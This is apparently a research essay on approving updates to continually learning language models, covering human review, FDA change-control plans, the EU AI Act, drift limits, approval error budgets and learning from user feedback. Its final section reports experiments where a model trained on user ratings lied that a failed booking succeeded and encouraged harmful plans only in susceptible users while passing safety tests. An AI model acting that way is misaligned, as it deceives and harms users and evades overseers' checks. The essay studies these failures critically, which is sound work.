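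A reviewer can also weigh gains and losses that have no common unit. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, and compared ways of preserving its safety. One method ended with a safety score of 67.4 and a score of 59.2 on the new subjects. Another scored 64.8 and 60.9. Taking these averages at face value, a script can choose between the two models only if someone has decided what safety is worth. If one point of safety is worth w points of skill, the safer model wins when

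2.6w > 1.7

which means when w is above about 0.65. No experiment can determine w, and a hospital may want a different value from a software company. The safety score also gives equal weight to refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, so a nine-point fall in refusals lowers it by only three points. A person can look at the parts and ask what changed.

The reply is that a person choosing between these models also uses some value of w, perhaps a different one each week. Writing that value down in advance would at least make the choice consistent and let others criticise it.

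Finally, a reviewer can reject a release because the results look odd or because nobody understands why a score changed, without having to name a failed test. GitHub's team rejected nearly thirty candidates in one summer. A script can also block a release, but only for reasons that someone has written into it.

Human review only works if the reviewer can refuse an update and is willing to do so. In an aside, Barez doubts that developers really care what a government institute's report says, or that the institute would say anything to upset them. An employee with a launch date to meet could feel similar pressure.

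### The cost of waiting

Freezing a model has a downside, because the model keeps its existing faults. Barez concedes that a frozen CodeBot trained in January won't know about a library released in March, and that it will repeat a mistake even after a hundred corrections.

A rough inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the chance that an update is bad, r the chance that a reviewer catches a bad one, and H the harm it would otherwise do before someone stopped it. Let d be the days that review takes and g the daily benefit of a good update. Ignoring the reviewer's wages and good updates rejected by mistake, review is worth the wait when

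q × r × H > (1 − q) × d × g

Supporters of review think H is large because lost refusals can go unnoticed for a long time, while supporters of automatic updating think the right-hand side is large because the delay recurs with every update. Better automatic tests would catch more bad updates before a person sees them, which would lower q and weaken the case for review.

Frequent updates also make it harder to keep r high. A person approving every Composer release could face nearly five decisions a day, some of them at night. Most would probably be approvals, and a reviewer who has approved two hundred checkpoints in a row may not examine the next one very carefully.

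### Four proposals for models that keep learning

Barez lists four possible responses to the problem, none of which requires a person to approve each update.

He suggests drift bounds, which would set a measurable limit on how far a model could move from the version that evaluators tested before it needed a new evaluation. *SafeAnchor* contains an early version. After each new subject, software measures how many of 200 harmful prompts the model refuses. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, it runs 200 steps of repair training. The comparison has to be with the original model because, if each version could be 5% worse than the one before, ten updates could reduce the refusal rate to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of where it started.

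Update logs would record what the model learned from deployment, so that people could later work out how its behaviour had changed.

Barez also proposes separating the stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Guo, Wu and Yiu attempt something like this inside an adapter. Their method, *SafeAnchor*, finds the directions of change that matter most for safety and limits training along them. After training on three subjects in turn, the protected model's safety score had fallen from 91.4 to 85.2, while an unprotected model's score was 43.6. The protected model scored 61.4 on the new subjects, against 62.7 without protection. These results are encouraging, but the experiments covered only two small models from 2023 and three rounds of training. Springer and colleagues caution that training can start clear of the sensitive directions and later move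 into them. *SafeAnchor* recalculates those directions after each subject, but not during training on it.

Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need continuing access to its training data and weights, which they don't normally have.

Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually make such monitoring practical. After every update, software might check whether the fifty or so internal features that produce refusals were still there, instead of testing the model on large numbers of prompts. But the Llama model that Guo, Chen and colleagues retrained still had a refusal signal while it complied with most harmful requests, so a monitor would also have to check that the signal still controlled the answer.

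Barez admits that none of his four proposals is fully developed, so supporters of human review can reasonably ask that people keep approving releases until at least one is.

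## The case for automatic updates within limits approved in advance

Regulators of medical software already use something like Barez's drift bounds. In the United States, the maker of a program that reads scans can submit a plan for future updates along with the program. If the regulator approves both, the maker can release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

Supporters of pre-approved limits want to treat language models the same way. People would make fewer decisions and could spend longer on each. Instead of approving nearly five Composer releases a day, someone could spend two weeks on a single plan and bring in expert testers.

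The plan would have to state how much skill a developer may trade for safety, or the reverse, before anyone prefers a particular candidate. This is difficult because people have to choose the limits before they know how the model will change.

### Change plans for medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting software makers plan their updates in advance. Until then, the FDA had approved only locked algorithms, which stay the same after approval, according to *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the FDA gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition keeps the three-part plan.

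The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and why. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same population and the same type of signal may qualify. A plan can't change what the device is for. The description also covers how often updates will come and whether every hospital will get the same version.

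The next part is the modification protocol, in which the maker explains how it will manage data and retrain, test and release the model. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and links each planned change to a particular test. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

The last part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

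One of FDA's examples, which Healthcare Dive describes, is intensive care software that uses patients' heart, blood pressure and blood oxygen readings. Suppose its maker wants fewer false alarms. The description might allow retraining on new recordings from the same kinds of monitor. The protocol might require false alarms to fall while the software still catches at least 95% of real emergencies, measured at hospitals that supplied no training data. The impact assessment might identify a risk that the retrained software misses more emergencies in older patients, and the protocol would then need a separate pass mark for them. (The details of this plan are invented.)

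FDA accepts that software may implement some updates automatically, which it also calls continuous learning, but the maker must identify these updates in the plan. FDA treats them as more complex and suggests "boundaries or guardrails" that define their range. It doesn't promise to approve a plan with automatic updates, and it advises makers to discuss one with its staff before applying. The guidance also cites quality rules that require manufacturers to review, approve and record design changes. So once a plan is approved, FDA doesn't have to approve each update separately, but people at the company may still have to.

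An update that follows the plan needs no new submission. If the plan doesn't list the change, the maker must determine under the ordinary rules whether the change needs one. If the plan lists the change but the maker departs from the protocol, or the update misses its pass mark, a new submission is probably needed before release. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. A maker that departs from its plan and releases the update anyway risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

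### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. These include certain safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a system legally counts as new after a substantial modification, so the provider has to repeat the assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

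Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). The European Commission's page on *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". CERRE thinks the exception can cover online learning from user interactions, as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

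The scope of the exception is still unclear. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications, and the software becomes slightly more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. Whether that is routine maintenance or a substantial modification may depend on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment, so providers have a reason to write it broadly. In the United States, the FDA limits the same incentive by asking for a few specific changes.

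The high-risk duties haven't started yet. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The FDA's guidance applies only to medical devices, and the European exception applies only to high-risk systems, so neither covers chatbots in general. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose model does become the provider of a high-risk system. But CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no baseline for judging whether a later change is substantial.

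### How acceptable updates add up to a bad model

Suppose a model scores 90 on a test, and the plan allows an update to score up to one point less than the version it replaces. If each update scores one point less than the last, the model scores 70 after 20 updates, even though every update met the limit.

In general, if the starting score is S₀ and each update may lose ε points, the only floor after n updates is

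S₀ − nε

Comparing every candidate with the original model fixes this, because no released version can then score below S₀ − ε, however many updates there are. In the example, the developer could release the version that scores 89 but not the one that scores 88.

Medical statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. It arises in drug trials that test only whether a new treatment is not much worse than the current one. If each new treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with an inferior drug. Feng and colleagues studied what happens when software makers can propose updates far more often than drug companies can run trials.

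Their rule for an acceptable update looks stricter than the one in the example. An update must be better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on any other. They used two measures, sensitivity (the share of sick people the tool identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). But one update can lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next can lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable under the rule, but together they make the tool 1.25 points worse on both measures.

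Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 steps, with a new proposal at each step. In a second simulation of 100 steps, the proposals improved for the first 15 steps and then alternated every ten steps between getting worse and getting better. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each simulation.

| What a candidate must match | Updates approved, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity | Updates approved, alternating proposals | Final sensitivity |
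|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| The previous version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| The original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

When the proposed updates kept getting worse, comparing each one with the previous version let the tool's sensitivity fall by about seven points. The tests rejected the great majority of proposals, but the nine they approved were enough to cause this drop.

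Comparison with the original prevented most of that loss, but it worked poorly in the second simulation because the tool improved early on, and almost any later version could then beat the original. Suppose the model in the first example rises from 90 to 95. A limit of one point below the original would still let its score fall to 89, a drop of six points in a single approved update. A candidate should therefore be compared with every version the developer has approved. If there is only one score, comparing it with the highest-scoring approved version is enough.

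US law has a partial safeguard of this kind. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, FDA requires the new device to be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later submission. This rule governs applications for new devices. For updates under the plan itself, the protection depends on how the maker wrote the pass marks.

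### Errors over many approvals

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a developer can measure a model's quality exactly. Real tests use a sample of cases, and a bad update may pass by luck. A conventional statistical test limits the chance of this to 5%. For 20 bad candidates with independent test results, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Only bad candidates count here. If one Composer update in ten were bad, Cursor would produce 20 bad ones in about six weeks.

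Feng and colleagues designed an approval policy in which the tests of proposed updates share an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and the total over any window of 15 steps can't exceed 0.2. If the tests share it equally, each one may let a bad update through only a little over 1% of the time. Once a step drops out of the window, its share returns to the budget. The policy compares each candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first one the candidate fails to match. It uses only data collected after the developer proposes the candidate, so the developer can't have fitted the model to the test data.

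Under this policy, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps is at most 0.2. This bound is proved for any updates the developer submits, including harmful ones and ones adapted to earlier results, so it doesn't depend on the developer's good faith.

The guarantee also covers only one 15-step window at a time. An average of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps is one per 75 steps, which would be about one every 16 days at Cursor's pace. To hold the expected number to 0.2 over a year of five-hourly releases, the budget would have to cover 1,752 tests, each with an error rate of only about 0.01%. Very few good updates could pass such strict tests without a great deal of data.

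Feng and colleagues offer a looser policy for developers who can tolerate an occasional drop in performance. It enlarges the budget whenever a new version proves better than the last benchmark. Approval alone doesn't enlarge the budget, because a company could then increase it by switching back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

Strict tests also delay good updates. In another simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing body of data, and the proposed updates improved on average, though some were worse than earlier versions. The tool's sensitivity averaged 92% over the 40 steps with no approval test and 83% under the strict policy, although it reached about 95% by the end in both cases. This result supports automatic updates, but it depends on the proposed updates improving on average.

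Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A developer that releases several versions a day would presumably need those reviews more often.

The guarantees also assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) repeats this restriction and looks for methods that work without it. The restriction matters because when the quality of different versions rose and fell at different times in the original study, the strict policy sometimes approved a worse model while it was temporarily performing well. Sensitivity then averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a tool that never changed.

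This assumption is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from deployment. One of the main reasons to update a coding assistant is that programmers have moved to new libraries and new kinds of task, and the guarantee may fail under those conditions.

### Would this work for a language model?

Developers can often check the output of diagnostic software against a right answer. ContaCT, one of the examples in Feng and colleagues, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Measured against neuroradiologists' readings, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. A developer can test whether an update improves those figures.

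Some medical software is harder to check. Feng and colleagues also discuss a blood test for cancer, whose results are checked against whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. Doctors may apply different definitions, and the test result may change what patients and doctors do next.

A general assistant has this problem on a much larger scale. It writes code, explains contracts, refuses some requests and comforts people, and no single score covers all of that. A developer could set a limit for each behaviour, but the limits soon get in each other's way. Suppose there are 100 tests, and a harmless update passes each one 99% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all of them with probability

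0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The developer would then block nearly two thirds of its harmless updates. It could use more test cases. It could also allow a few failures or loosen the limits, but either change would let more bad updates through. The developer would still have no limits on behaviour that nobody thought of.

FDA's first requirement, a list of specific changes, is even harder to apply to language models. "Retrain all the weights on this week's conversations" describes a procedure, but reviewers could predict very little from it about how the model will behave afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues made Llama answer most harmful requests by training it on 100 harmless examples. A plan that allowed only small amounts of harmless data would have permitted that update. For a language model, most of the protection has to come from limits on measured behaviour.

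The approach suits narrower products better. A plan for Cursor's Tab or GitHub's next-edit model could limit changes in how often the model shows a suggestion. A limit of 10% in either direction would have stopped GitHub's April 2025 release, which showed 17.9% more suggestions and annoyed developers. But it would also have stopped the later GitHub versions and the new Tab model, which all deliberately cut suggestions by more than 10%. A limit on increases alone would have stopped only the April release. That limit is easy to choose now, but someone writing the plan in March 2025 would have had to guess that too many suggestions was the danger.

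A good limit could have halted automatic releases when Composer developed its habit of asking questions instead of editing. For example, a plan could have set how far the share of responses containing edits was allowed to fall below the original version's. Once the share passed that limit, releases would have stopped and a person would have had to look. Cursor fixed the problem with a new reward function, which under rules like the FDA's would probably count as a change to the protocol and need new approval. The developer could go back to an earlier version in the meantime, but users would have to wait for the repair.

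It also matters who approves the plan. The FDA can refuse a medical company's plan, and the company can't loosen the pass marks later without the agency's permission. Cursor also requires updates to pass automated tests, but a company that sets its own limits can change them when a promising update fails. An AI developer could ask an outside body to approve its limits, or it could at least publish them so that customers would notice if they changed.

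An update can also cause problems for other software that depends on the model. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program releases an update that its plan allows and that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two programs may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. The hospital at least has only a few programs to check. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, each with its own instructions and software built around how the old version behaved, and it would have to write limits for products it has never seen.

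## What users' reactions can and cannot teach a model

Every way of approving updates assumes that users' reactions contain something worth learning. If they don't, updating quickly only spreads mistakes sooner, and careful reviewers spend their time rejecting proposed updates. Researchers have tested this assumption on benchmarks, with simulated users and, less often, on live traffic. The source of a result matters because simulated users give much more usable feedback than real ones.

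### How common and how informative each reaction is

Ratings are easy to read but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback and that these users often hold extreme opinions. A heart also doesn't show what the user liked, which could be the facts, the tone or the end of the conversation.

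Meta's team chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts and come back more often.

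Acceptance data is far more plentiful, because users accept or reject every suggestion that Cursor's Tab shows. But each decision provides only one bit of information, and the user often makes it before running the code. An edit gives the developer more information, since it shows which words the user replaced and with what. Edits can still mislead, for example when a programmer rewrites a correct line because she has changed her mind about the design.

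In a follow-up message, a user can say what was wrong with a response and sometimes how to fix it. About 12% of the 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used contained a sign of dissatisfaction, and 5% contained a sign of satisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found far more feedback in about a hundred conversations labelled by hand. Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and in 43 of 74 in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. The sample was small, and the paper counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing detail as negative feedback. The measured rate of feedback therefore depends a good deal on how a developer defines it.

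Software also has trouble finding feedback in users' messages. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check every user message after the first in a conversation for feedback. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better.

Silence is the most common reaction and the least informative, since a user may leave because the answer was perfect or because she has given up. Developers still have to decide how to count it. Meta's team labelled a message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so silence and dislike got the same label. They then raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%, or 100,000 out of a million examples. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages.

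### Learning from the next message

A model can often correct itself after a user complains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the model to give the better answer before anyone complains.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user points out that she asked for YES or NO only.

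The software now gives the same model the original request together with the complaint, which it labels as a future message to use for guidance. It doesn't ask for a new reply. It goes through the old reply one token at a time and records how probable the model now finds each token. Write x for the conversation up to the reply, y for the reply and o for the user's next message. The score for the token in position i is

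Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that position. A negative score means that the complaint made the token less probable, and training then makes the model less likely to write it in that situation.

Suppose the model gives YES the same probability with and without the complaint, since the complaint has nothing to do with whether water is wet. YES then scores ln 1, which is 0, so training does not push its probability up or down. Suppose also that, after YES, the model originally gave a comma a probability of 0.8 and stopping a probability of 0.2, and that seeing the complaint changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The comma scores ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.08, while stopping would have scored ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50. Training therefore makes the model more likely to stop after YES, the only word the user wanted.

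The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds up the gap between the two sets of probabilities at every position:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The bar marks the version that has seen the complaint, which stays fixed while the other one moves towards it. In the example, the gap after YES is

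0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

and it would be zero if the model behaved without the complaint as it does with it. This is self-distillation, as in Patel's proposal, with a single message in place of a whole session.

This is a policy gradient like Cursor's, but each token gets its own score, so a complaint about one word doesn't have to count against the rest of the reply.

The method also copes with many irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 × 4, the scores for the email were close to zero, because the second request contained no information about how to write the email.

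Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for changes. About 14,000 of these conversations had a follow-up message, and they yielded about 50,000 examples. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of random WildChat conversations. The table gives its scores.

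| Benchmark | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected conversations are modest, and those from random ones are small enough that some may be due to chance. The scores are reported without margins of error, which makes this hard to judge. Results also varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points in maths and coding.

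The benefit seems to come from the users' messages. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was also off-policy. A developer who used its own model's recent conversations wouldn't have this problem.

Simulated users produced much larger effects. One always wanted short, casual answers written for beginners. After 50 of its messages, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model soon adapted. But this user had a single preference and was told to comment on nothing else. The model that played the user also judged the answers, using the same description of the user's preference.

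Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". An unrelated message has little effect because it doesn't change the model's predictions, but a message that pushes for a harmful answer may change them a great deal, and the method then uses that change as a training signal.

Their own theory shows why. They assume that users write messages that reflect how much they value a reply, and that the model takes in those messages as a perfect statistician would. If one then averages over the messages a user might send, the score for the whole reply is

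r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the value of the reply to that user and Z is a normalising term. Training therefore moves the model towards what the person in the conversation wants. If she wants help breaking into a network, the formula has no term for anyone else's interests. The researchers suggest writing principles into the prompt that contains the complaint, so that the model interprets the feedback in their light. They offer this as a possibility and don't test it.

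### Other ways to extract a lesson

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a model that learns from whole sessions instead of single messages, which is closer to what Patel proposes.

The model first plays a number of games, then reads the transcripts one at a time and builds up a list of general lessons. A frozen copy of the model with the list in its prompt acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's own predictions, made without the list, towards the teacher's. The loss is much the same as before, with the list in place of the user's message. The improved model then plays again, and the cycle repeats.

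Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games, in which the model had to cross a grid without falling into holes or push a box to a target, without being told the rules. Its pass rate rose over successive rounds in both games. In the grid game, a small model's replies also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round, so it was solving the puzzles with less reasoning. Adding lessons to the prompt eventually stopped helping as the list took up more of the prompt. Training the lessons into the weights raised the pass rate further, which supports Patel's view that text alone isn't enough, at least for models of this size.

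However, a game gives accurate feedback when a player falls into a hole, while a user may be mistaken or polite, or may want something the next user doesn't. The results are therefore weak evidence about learning from users. The experiment also had no gate, since the final checkpoint from each round was passed on without being compared with any other.

*DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues' method, uses only complaints. The bad example is a reply that dissatisfied a real user. For the good example, the current model writes a new reply after reading the complaint. Training then raises the probability of the new reply relative to the old one, and the updated model writes the good examples for the next round. The method assumes, without checking, that the new reply is better.

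Qwen2.5-7B initially scored 48.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. After two rounds of training with this method on all the complaints, it scored 51.7. A rival method, which used replies that had satisfied users as good examples, lowered the score to 37.9. Those replies came from ChatGPT conversations and may have been worse than what the newer model could already write, as in Kleine Buening's imitation test.

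The same model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but this overstates the method's benefit. Adjusted for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of that gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a poor reply was followed by one the user liked, which alone raised the adjusted rate to 42.1%.

A complaint can also be valid for one user but wrong to apply to everyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to all users with the same question, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them.

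*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method that splits each user message into separate points and compares each point with the original request. A "Fix" is something every correct answer would need, such as the right date. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a kitchen analogy. A "Null" is anything else, including new requests and remarks too vague to act on.

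SLIFT then trains two adapters. One learns the Fixes by self-distillation and changes the model's default answers. The other learns from the Specs when to leave an answer alone and when to suggest a change. Neither adapter trains on Nulls. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. On these figures, a developer who trained the default behaviour on whole messages would mostly be using feedback that shouldn't change it.

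With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on held-out tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. Kleine Buening's method, in the version Li and colleagues ran, reached 49.6. SLIFT's gains were smaller with real feedback. Ministral3-14B, another open model, improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its knowledge score hardly changed. On new requests from the same kind of real conversation, its win rate against the original replies rose by only about one point.

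Li and colleagues trace part of the difference to the quality of the feedback. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, showed what was wrong and gave the model something to act on. In the simulated data, 97.0% of tasks had such feedback, compared with 50.4% in the real data. After they adjusted for the kinds of task, the shares were 96.7% and 54.0%. A developer who tests a learning loop on simulated users should expect it to work less well after release.

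Sorting doesn't solve the problem of bad faith either. SLIFT checks whether a correction fits the task but doesn't separately check whether it is true, so a user who confidently supplies the wrong date could produce a Fix.

### When feedback added nothing

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a user's complaint adds anything to training that a developer couldn't get by asking a better model to answer the request again.

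Liu and colleagues took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one from the request alone and one after reading the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set of answers or the other and tested them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark. WildBench has longer requests from real users, and they used a sample of 500.

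| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Both of Vicuna's WildBench results were below its score of 26.0 before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

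Complaints weren't a good guide to where a model needed work, either. Models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well on WildBench as models trained on new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. A cruder method, which only encourages replies users liked and discourages those they disliked, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score and barely changed its MT-Bench score, but improved most of Mistral's results.

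These results don't contradict Kleine Buening's. Her team compared a model before and after it learned from its users, without help from a stronger model. Liu and colleagues compared users' complaints with a stronger model's fresh answers, and the stronger model was hard to beat. The first comparison is more relevant to the developer of a leading model, who has no stronger model to copy from. A company that adapts a small open model may find it cheaper and safer to ask a better model than to learn from its customers' complaints.

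Don-Yehiya and colleagues think Liu's team underestimated feedback because of how they measured it. To test this, they deliberately damaged good answers, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then had two models revise the damaged answers, with and without feedback about the fault, and did the same with real complaints from public conversations. The table shows how often the revisions addressed the problem.

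| Model revising the answer | Damaged answers, no feedback | Damaged answers, feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, though the stronger one needed it less. For cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When the complaints were real, it chose the successful revision only 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% of the time if Qwen3-8B had.

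The proposed explanation is that a model often can't detect a fault that it couldn't have fixed without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions to damaged answers, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault unaided and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

The reply also has weaknesses. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with a person's on damaged answers (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on real complaints (0.24), so the percentages for real conversations are unreliable. The experiment also tested revising an answer, which is easier than training a model to do better on the next request. It therefore explains Liu's comparisons of individual answers better than it explains the poor scores on WildBench, where the models faced new questions.

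But this finding complicates approval, because many automated tests rely on a model to compare answers. If that model can't detect the differences users noticed, the test could reject an update because of an improvement learned from those users.

### When approval and benefit come apart

Even a perfect reading of users' reactions would show only what they approved of at the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training on this approval can lead to manipulation and deception, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. After each round, the new version talked to more simulated users and learned from their ratings.

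In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs again and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it began to do within a few rounds.

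Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers then made only a small minority of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else normal advice.

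A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a susceptible user gives +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and everyone else does the opposite. If v is the share of susceptible users, the average reward for each way of behaving is

- encouraging everyone: 2v − 1
- giving everyone sound advice: 1 − 2v
- encouraging only susceptible users: 1

With v at 2%, sound advice for everyone earns 0.96. Targeting earns 1. The difference is small, but nothing in the reward pushes the other way, and the model needs only some clue to who is who. (The rewards are invented.)

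The fault is also hard to find afterwards. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, about two should involve susceptible users, but there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none will. Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the models' results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

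Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated users don't represent real users in general, and argue only that a small minority might react this way. Later work on real conversations gives this some support, as Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of the users who praised the model had been trying to get past its safety rules and were encouraging it to go on. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering GPT-4o update, a milder case of people-pleasing in a live product.

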